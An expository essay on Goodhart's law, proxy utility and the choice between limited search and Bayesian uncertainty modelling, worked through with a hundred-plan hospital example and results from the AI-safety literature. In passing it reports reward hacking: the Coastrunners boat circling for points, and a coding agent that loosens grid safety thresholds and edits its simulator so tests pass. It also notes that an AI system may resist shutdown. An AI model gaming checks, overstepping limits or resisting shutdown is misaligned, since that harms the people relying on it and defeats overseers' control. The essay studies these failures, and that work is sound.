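# Limiting the search or modelling the uncertainty: how to act on a goal you may have specified wrongly

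## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, an institution or a machine, should choose among actions. Its standard advice is to give every possible outcome a number for how good it is, then take the action whose outcomes are best on average. This requires the right numbers, which people seldom have. They usually have a measure that stands in for what they want, as a test score stands in for education, and an agent that maximises such a measure can produce an outcome nobody wanted. One remedy is to make the agent search less hard for the highest score. Another is to let it keep maximising, but with numbers that account for uncertainty about the measure. Comparing the two remedies requires a few terms and a problem small enough to work through by hand.

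### Expected utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o

Here U(o), the utility of outcome o, is a real number that measures how preferable o is to the alternatives, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. An expected utility maximiser chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Briggs illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

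Briggs then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes stays the same, but the better choice is now to leave the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. The unit and the zero point don't matter, since multiplying every utility by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which act is best. So an imperfect measure can rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong choice when outcomes are uncertain.

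Utility also differs from money, or any other quantity of goods. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that goods have diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less value than the one before. On this view, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 and a pauper cannot, because the same sums are worth different amounts to them. Maximising expected utility therefore explains the pauper's caution without a special rule, provided that the utility function reflects these diminishing returns.

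A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), on rivals to expected utility theory, describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to given ends. It divides the theory into three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm that the agent should follow the expected value calculated from them. Of the two remedies, limiting the search replaces the norm, whereas modelling the uncertainty keeps the norm and corrects the utility and probability functions.

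### True utility, proxy utility and hidden loss

People who care about health may count steps, and people who care about good research may count citations. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) starts from cases like these in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The paper uses "true utility" for the standard that matters, which nobody has written down in full, and "proxy utility" for the simplified function that someone maximises in its place. A proxy may leave out some of the features that matter, usually because they are hard to measure. It may include the right features with the wrong weights, as when someone who doesn't know how important x and y are simply adds them up. It may also track a different feature that people chose because they believed it was correlated with the one they cared about.

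Anyone who applies decision theory to a real problem ends up using an imperfect proxy for the true utility function, because nobody can simply write the true one down. Neth presents this difficulty as a dilemma. A broad utility function, sensitive to many features of the world, could plausibly capture what people value, but nobody can state it explicitly enough to make decisions with it. A narrow one, sensitive to little besides money, for example, is easy to state and use, but for most people it is not a plausible measure of value.

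The size of the error needs a name too. The hidden loss of an action is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility:

hidden loss = proxy utility − true utility

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the same relation in terms of rewards. An action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer has stated, and an implicit reward, which the designer has not. A hidden loss is a negative implicit reward. In one of Carey's examples, engineers trained a learning system to play Coastrunners, a boat-racing game. The system raised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost over and over. It never finished the race, so its score did not reflect what the designers had wanted.

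The harm a hidden loss does depends on how likely the agent is to choose an option that has it. That likelihood depends in part on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a rule for choosing favours high proxy scores. Suppose there are 100 options, with proxy scores from 1 to 100, one for each whole number. Drawing one option at random gives an average score of 50.5. Drawing two and keeping the higher-scoring one gives an average of about 67, keeping the highest of ten gives about 92, and searching all the options gives 100. Only the pressure changes between these cases; the proxy and the options stay the same. Whether true utility rises with the score depends on which options have the hidden losses.

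### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. His remark has since become a general but vague law about measures and targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes it more precise, defining a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimisation. In this report, a Goodhart failure occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the person who cared about the goal with less true utility than the proxy indicates, or with less than before. The paper builds on Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* and distinguishes four mechanisms.

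Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy equals true utility plus random error, because the options with the highest scores tend to be ones whose scores the error has raised. A coach who picks players by height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four kinds because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the most benign, since, as Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, someone who faces only this kind of failure should still choose the option with the highest score. That option is likely to be worse than its score suggests, but every option with a lower score is a worse bet.

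In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal across the ordinary range but can fail at very high scores, which lie outside that range. For example, height ordinarily helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two sources. People may have fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, dropping terms that become large in extreme ones. Or the world itself may work differently past a certain point, in which case even a formula that is exactly right for the ordinary range gives no protection. The natural precaution is to choose an option with a high score that is still within the familiar range.

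Causal Goodhart arises when the agent raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, and take up basketball. The failure is often a mistake about cause and effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant observe that it can also happen when the agent had no false beliefs about the situation before it acted. For example, a planner may know exactly how the wind blows across a region and then put up so many windmills that the wind changes.

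Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that little is known about how to prevent this kind of failure. An employer can keep the measure secret from the staff, but secrecy is unlikely to hold against an opponent much cleverer than whoever set the measure. The adversary can also come from within the search itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain options that themselves carry out adversarial strategies.

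Demski and Garrabrant also roughly order the four kinds of failure by when they tend to appear as optimisation pressure grows: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this is right, a good record under light pressure is weak evidence of how a system will behave under heavy pressure. Extremal failures may give no sign until the search is strong enough to reach the region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, and an adversary has good reason to behave well during testing.

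### The two responses

Proponents of limited search conclude that we should distrust any proxy once it is strongly optimised. Limited search covers several rules: satisficing, which accepts an option that reaches a set level; quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of ordinary actions; and capped optimisation, which stops the process at a fixed limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, made the case in *New paper* (2015), which announced a paper on quantilizers by its researcher Jessica Taylor. *New paper* argues that maximisation can lead to unintended solutions when the utility function does not quantify everything its operators care about. For example, a system whose only task was to make money on the stock market would take no account of whether it crashed the market. An agent that looks for good strategies rather than the very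 best seems less likely to find such an unconventional one, though MIRI acknowledges that it also gives up some of the benefits of maximising.

Abram Demski doubts that an agent could keep its full power and avoid the problem simply by considering several candidate utility functions at once. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he argues that averaging functions that are each somewhat wrong produces another function that is somewhat wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure than its parts, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited pressure. It encourages the agent to hedge, but only weakly, because the agent will still accept an outcome that is terrible according to one candidate if enough of the others gain moderately. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds that the actions that look best usually lie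 far from the region where designers have much data on true value, so the agent judges them mostly by its prior assumptions.

Proponents of modelling the uncertainty explain the same failures differently. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong argues that people fear the outcome of maximisation because they implicitly know something about their own values that the utility function leaves out. For example, a function that just adds friendship and fun can rate a world with twice as much friendship and no fun as equal to a world with a good measure of both, though most people would not. Armstrong blames the sum, which lacks diminishing returns, rather than the maximisation. He proposes adding the missing knowledge and having the agent maximise a mixture utility, the average of the candidate functions weighted by their probabilities.

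Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) turns this into a challenge to cautious rules in general. Anyone who recommends such a rule presumably has a reason to think it will do better. That reason is information, which the agent can add to the mixture and use to weigh the danger against everything else at stake. A cautious rule outside the mixture cannot do this weighing. For instance, a rule that considers only the worst-off candidate function may give up any amount of value for a tiny chance of doing better on that function.

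The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Demski grants that maximising would be the best strategy if the true utility function were drawn from the agent's own probability distribution and that distribution also covered everything that can count as evidence. Armstrong grants that no mixture of candidate utility functions helps when all of them omit a key variable. For example, a system whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness, whatever function of those two it maximises. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of what a proxy leaves out people can identify and write down before an agent starts to optimise it. The answer is probably different for a hospital rota than for the future of civilisation.

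### The hundred-plan example

A hospital must choose one of 100 scheduling plans. It sees only a proxy for each plan's true utility, a score based on, say, how many patients the staff can treat under that plan. The scores run from 1 to 100 with no ties. In ordinary practice, hospitals use every plan equally often. For 99 of the plans, the score equals the true utility. The remaining plan has a loss of 1,000 that the score does not count, perhaps because it leaves the emergency department without a surgeon on certain nights.

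In case A, a randomly chosen plan has the loss, so each plan has a 1 in 100 chance of having it, whatever its score. In case B, the plan with a score of 100 has the loss.

Maximising the proxy means taking the top plan. In case A this gives 100 − (1/100 × 1,000) = 90 on average. In case B it gives 100 − 1,000 = −900. The opposite policy is to copy ordinary practice, which here means drawing one of the 100 plans at random. The average score is then 50.5 and the chance of drawing the bad plan is 1 in 100, so copying gives 50.5 − (1/100 × 1,000) = 40.5 on average in both cases.

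| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 90 | −900 |
| Copy ordinary practice | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Case A is milder even than regressional Goodhart, in which the overstatement tends to grow with the score. The expected hidden loss is 10 at every score, so ranking the plans by score also ranks them by expected true utility. The maximiser is therefore right to take the top plan, though it will still get −900 one time in a hundred. Case B is a stark form of extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy is accurate for 99 plans and fails only for the one that full optimisation selects. An adversary who knew that the hospital would take the top plan would put the loss there too.

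Copying does 49.5 worse than maximising in case A and 940.5 better in case B. If p is the probability of case B, maximising gives 90 − 990p on average, which is better than the 40.5 from copying only when p is below 0.05. A hospital choosing between only these two policies should therefore maximise if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the loss is unrelated to the score, and copy if it is less sure. The calculation relies on the hospital's estimate of p, which a proponent of limited search would not trust. It also leaves out every policy between the two extremes, and anything the hospital may know about where hidden losses tend to occur. The rules in later sections are applied to the same 100 plans.

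## Finding out whether more optimisation of the proxy will do harm

In the hundred-plan example, the choice between maximising and copying depended on the probability that the plan with the highest score has the hidden loss. Anyone with a real proxy has to estimate something similar before choosing a rule. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a proxy and a target can be positively correlated among ordinary outcomes even though the policy that maximises the proxy does not maximise the target. Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on what the proxy leaves out, whether the agent can trade those things for a higher score, and how large the hidden losses are among the highest-scoring options.

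### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features. People always prefer more of each feature, but each uses up resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Their first theorem is that if an agent maximises such a proxy and the process settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

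To prove this, suppose that the process settled while an omitted feature was still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce that feature slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the agent had not finished maximising it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best allocation gives each feature 5, for a total utility of 20. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If no feature can fall below zero, maximising the sum of those two gives each about 7.1 and the others nothing, for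 a total utility of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level, whichever pair of features the designers reward.

Neth gives a smaller example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. The best achievable state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, which lowers true utility to about 4.25.

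Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. The route matters too. If the agent starts at (3, 3) and gives up beauty only when it has to, it passes through these states:

| State (x, y) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

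Gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. An agent that starts at (2, 2) and follows the same policy also reaches (4, 2), where true utility is 6, before true utility falls to 4.25. Full optimisation leaves the agent slightly better off than at the start, but much worse off than if it had stopped at (4, 2).

### When the omission leads to a loss

The theorem alone does not establish harm, because sometimes an omitted feature should be at its lower bound. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. The agent then chooses x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises true utility.

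Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, ignoring the lower bounds, the feasible states that reach any given level of true utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would bring true utility down to about −5.7, while the extra ten-unit fall in beauty would raise the proxy by less than 0.1.

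Diminishing returns and the growing sacrifices needed for each further gain help to produce this pattern. Trades that were worthwhile at first become bad ones, and an agent that sees only the proxy keeps making them. Armstrong wants the function that the agent maximises to have diminishing returns, which would discourage such trades. When only the true utility has them, leaving something out of the proxy does more harm.

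Neth has two objections to Compactness. First, it is too weak to explain why optimisation does harm in practice, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. At (2, 2), for example, Compactness holds and maximising the proxy still beats doing nothing. Second, it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If true utility can never fall below some level, then every feasible state reaches that level, and without lower bounds on the features the set of those states is unbounded. Yet giving true utility a minimum does not make a bad proxy safe. Squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1, while keeping the order of the states, still leaves the same agent in the same corner.

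He offers two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its lower bound and every feasible state that puts this feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

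Actual Balance suggests asking whether any gain in the measured features could make up for an unmeasured feature falling as low as it could go. For the hospital's night-time surgeon cover, the answer is surely no. Answering the question only requires someone to rank states by value, not to put numbers on them. But Neth's results, like the theorem they build on, concern where optimisation ends, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

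With numbers, one can also work out how much a better measure is worth. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the highest attainable true utility and the true utility that maximising the proxy achieves, here 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4. Discovering the true utility function and maximising it is worth doing if it uses up less utility than that. Actual proxy loss replaces the highest attainable true utility with the true utility of the present state, and is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

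The model may exaggerate the conflict between features. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the mathematics of proxy failure, objects that the model gives every feature a cost and so leaves no room for improvements that help each other. In a real hospital, rested nurses may treat more patients, so an agent that maximises patient numbers has some reason to let them rest, but only until further rest stops raising the score.

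### Adding features, changing the proxy or stopping

The obvious remedy is to put more features into the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They prove a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the lowest acceptable performance, and v is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. A capable agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome if it tries, and p is the highest of these chances. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does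 not know which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to describe acceptable alternatives for a great many situations.

This result assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the number of bits can still be enormous. But they still assume that nothing can be learned about one group from another, and people rely heavily on that kind of learning when they explain what they want. The bound is therefore more convincing as an account of why listing exceptions fails than as an estimate of how much a designer must convey. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this failure with a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns,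 then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but they could not list every such trick beforehand.

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information designers can convey, some proxy within that limit does better than acting in ignorance if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof shows that a suitable level of optimisation exists but gives no way to find it.

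Another possibility is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent will approach the best state if it trades only between the features that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources, holds the others fixed, and receives an updated pair at regular intervals. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and its contribution to true utility, and that if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies helps, but all of them may miss the same feature. Obeying the axioms of decision theory is not enough either, since they guarantee only that the agent maximises some utility function, which could be a terrible one.

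Neth makes the more modest suggestion that people watch whether true utility is rising or falling, stop optimising the proxy when it falls, and then try to build a better one. This resembles early stopping in machine learning and requires knowing only the direction in which true utility is changing. He concedes that even this approach may be difficult, because the effects may be delayed, a natural disaster may lower true utility while the optimisation is helping, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

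### When the proxy contains random error

Regressional Goodhart requires no trade-off between features, only a noisy proxy. Write the score as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the hidden loss, which can now be negative as well as positive. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the expected true utility of an option that scores u:

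E[V | U = u] = u × Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = u × 1/2

The best of ten random draws scores about 2.2 on average and is worth about 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3, and the best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth 3.4. The expected value is always half the score, so the agent can correct its estimates by halving them, but searching more always helps.

This depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Under a normal distribution, they become rarer very quickly. Fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. A very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, and a very high total most likely combines one extreme value with one ordinary one. The extreme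 value will usually be X if X has the heavier tail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this into two theorems about an agent that picks at random from the options scoring above a threshold. Both assume that V and X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, raising the threshold eventually brings expected true utility back to the average over all options. If X's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and V has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

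A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* questions the word "catastrophic", since getting no benefit from optimisation is hardly a catastrophe. The authors reply that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning system loses a skill entirely. They add that the average may be terrible if choosing an option without optimisation means putting the world into a random state. How good the average option is therefore matters as much as the tail. In the hundred-plan example, the average option is an ordinary hospital rota, worth 40.5.

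In some of the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random option is worth 0.5 on average. If the error is small and follows an exponential distribution, selecting harder raises expected true utility to just below 1, after which further selection makes no difference. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because more optimisation doesn't help but does no damage. They find a strong Goodhart's law when the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail. In that case expected true utility rises, then drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5.

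The drop happens because, when errors follow a power law, the larger an error is already known to be, the further beyond that size we should expect it to go. Suppose a good option and a bad one both pass a high threshold. The bad one needed a larger error to pass, so it has probably exceeded the threshold by more. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and true utility among ordinary options is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even a high correlation of 0.9 allows only roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 allows the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The limit is much less strict in some other cases. When true utility also follows a power law,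 harm appears in one of their calculations only at around the top one in four million.

### When the error depends on the value

These results on noisy proxies all assume that the error is independent of true utility, which critics of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* think is unrealistic. One critic points out that smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. Optimising for smiles favours such a world, so the error will be largest where true utility is low.

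Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They also redefine the terms, using "strong" for cases where true utility falls to its minimum and "weak" for cases where it returns to the average.

| Outcome | What happens as the score threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | True utility approaches its maximum and the score remains informative | Heavy-tailed value, independent light-tailed error |
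| Benign | True utility approaches its maximum, though its correlation with the score among top options goes to zero | Normal value and normal error |
| Weak | True utility stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed value, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | True utility falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where value is low |

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, optimising the proxy remains benign even if the two are dependent. More generally, whenever value and error are jointly normal, expected true utility is a linear function of the score, so if it rises with the score among ordinary options, it also rises among extreme ones.

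In their heavy-tailed example, true utility cannot fall below 0, and the error tends to be larger when true utility is lower. As the threshold rises, expected true utility goes to 0, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, expected true utility is roughly 0.01 for one tail and 0.0001 for a lighter one. So a lighter tail is not always safer, and we need to know which options have the errors as well as how the errors are distributed.

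Kwa and colleagues give an even simpler warning. In their example, true utility V is standard normal. The score's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero for every value of V and has no heavy tail, yet expected true utility goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. This happens because a score of 6 is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an option that is really worth 6. If the same large error applied to every option, expected true utility would grow without limit, so the score fails as a target because it is more accurate for the best options.

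### What nobody can learn in advance

The tail of a proxy's error, and its relation to true utility, are therefore the most important things to know about the proxy and the hardest to observe. Suppose someone examines 1,000 randomly chosen options and finds no large hidden loss. They can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 options have one, but an agent that searches a million options may still come across nearly 3,000 that do.

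Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of two reward models, which are learned systems that score a language model's answers and serve as the proxy in its training. They used each reward model to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used one of them to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked approximately normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but found none extreme enough to change that conclusion. However, there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so they could not rule out a heavy tail. They also measured only the scores, because nobody can compute the errors without knowing the true utility. Other researchers had found that strong optimisation of small reward models reduces quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true utility.

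Even when the shape of the tail is known, the point at which optimisation turns harmful can be very sensitive to small differences. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores, that correct ones score higher on average, and that the scores of incorrect ones are more spread out. Taking the best of a few answers then helps, but taking the best of very many favours the incorrect ones. The crossover comes at roughly

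n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover is at about 7 answers. With the same difference in means, it is at about 3,000 answers if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and at about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Misjudging the difference in standard deviations by a few hundredths could therefore misplace the crossover by a factor of ten or more.

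A better test is to try the plans that the agent is likely to choose. If the hospital tries 20 of its plans at random, it has an 80 per cent chance of missing the bad one and seeing a perfect match between score and true utility. One trial of the top-scoring plan would show whether that plan is safe, provided that the hospital could run it without endangering patients and that any loss showed up during the trial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends more generally that people validate a proxy under the selection pressure they intend to apply.

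Such a test can still fail if using the system changes the world it operates in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers knew what the user liked but underestimated how much past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the designers' measure and true satisfaction was 0.8. The highest true satisfaction score was 56,539, but the algorithm the designers would have picked scored only 986.

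*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The evidence on tails supports that premise, but not knowing the breaking point also makes the limit hard to set. The chosen limit may lie beyond the breaking point, or so far short of it that the agent achieves little. Someone who models the uncertainty instead faces a similar difficulty, because they must assign probabilities to errors larger than any they have seen.

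## Writing uncertainty and diminishing returns into the utility function

Someone who distrusts a proxy but still wants to maximise expected utility has to account for that distrust in the calculation. They correct the estimated value of each option for likely error, average over the utility functions that might be the true one, and give those functions the diminishing returns that human values have. The agent still takes the option with the highest expected utility after these changes.

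### Correcting the estimates

Even an agent that knows exactly what matters has only rough estimates of how much of it each option will deliver. If the estimates are unbiased, so that the errors for each option average zero, an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

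Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v and t be the estimate and the true value of the chosen option, and let v′ and t′ be those of the option that is really the best. Then

v − t ≥ v − t′ ≥ v′ − t′

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than t′, and the second because no estimate is higher than v. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the overstatement on the left averages zero or more.

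In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. The effect is weaker when the options differ in value. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.22, and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Shared errors also weaken the effect, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option is chosen.

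The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the same effect in decision trees in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). A planner who will face further choices at several branches will overvalue the tree if they assume that the better-looking option at each branch will be worth its estimate. Gelman points out that the choices may still be good even though the forecast of their value is too high.

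Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* extends the argument to proxies, where the result is much the same as regressional Goodhart. The remedy for noisy estimates therefore also partly works for noisy proxies.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence. Before looking at the estimates, the agent writes down a prior distribution, which describes how good options of this kind usually are, and a distribution for the errors. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine them with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. When both distributions are normal, the calculation is

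corrected estimate = m + s² / (s² + d²) × (estimate − m)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and d is the standard deviation of the error. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is stronger for noisier estimates.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 10. For A the fraction is 9/10, so the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. For B it is 9/109, or about 0.08, so the corrected estimate is about 5.6. B's original estimate was 2 higher than A's, but its corrected estimate is almost 4 lower. B would have needed an original estimate of 59.5 to match A after correction.

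If both errors had been 3, the fraction would have been 1/2 for each option, the corrected estimates would have been 7.5 and 8.5, and B would have stayed ahead. When options share a prior and have equal errors, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. The previous section's rule of halving every score for the normally distributed proxy is the same formula with a prior mean of 0 and equal standard deviations.

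This correction removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the error distribution are right. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the agent knows only the estimate, so it needs the average true value for a given estimate. The corrected estimate is that average, so it remains right on average when the agent picks the option with the highest corrected estimate.

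A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example in which the correction changes the choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are labelled with the approximate number of coins inside. One box is labelled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of these are above 50, and the highest is 60, but all nine boxes actually contain 45 coins. Someone who knows how noisy the labels are has good reason to take the box labelled 50.

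The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, distinguishes estimating the winner's value accurately from minimising regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. A hospital that must budget for the results of its new rota needs an accurate estimate of them. One that only has to choose a rota can tolerate estimates that are too high, provided they are all too high by similar amounts.

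Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probability distributions. In the example above, option B wins only if its error is below about 2.2, and the agent may have little basis for telling whether it is. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly complains that corrected estimates rest on further estimates and might only hide old mistakes. The formula also assumes normal distributions. With heavy-tailed errors, shrinking a very high estimate by a fixed fraction can leave it far too high.

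### Averaging the candidate utility functions

Shrinkage deals with error around a known standard. If the agent doesn't know which standard is the right one, it can maximise the mixture utility:

mixture utility of an action = p₁ × U₁ + p₂ × U₂ + …

Writing uncertainty into the utility function makes an agent less extreme in some problems but not in others. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that can stand on a left, centre or right square and move one square per turn. One candidate utility function awards 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other awards 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, which gives it 0.501 per turn on average. Splitting its time equally yields less, because the robot gets nothing while it crosses the centre. If it spends ten turns on each side between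 crossings, for example, it averages about 0.455.

Armstrong defends letting a difference of 0.2 percentage points settle everything, although it seems wrong. He argues that someone who wants the robot on the right would endorse the policy if they had to choose before knowing which candidate the robot would find more probable. If each candidate is equally likely to come out ahead, going to the more probable side puts the robot on the right half of the time on average. Sharing the time between the sides gives this person less than half, because the robot wastes turns in the centre. The robot's policy is extreme and will be completely wrong almost half of the time, but no alternative is better on average.

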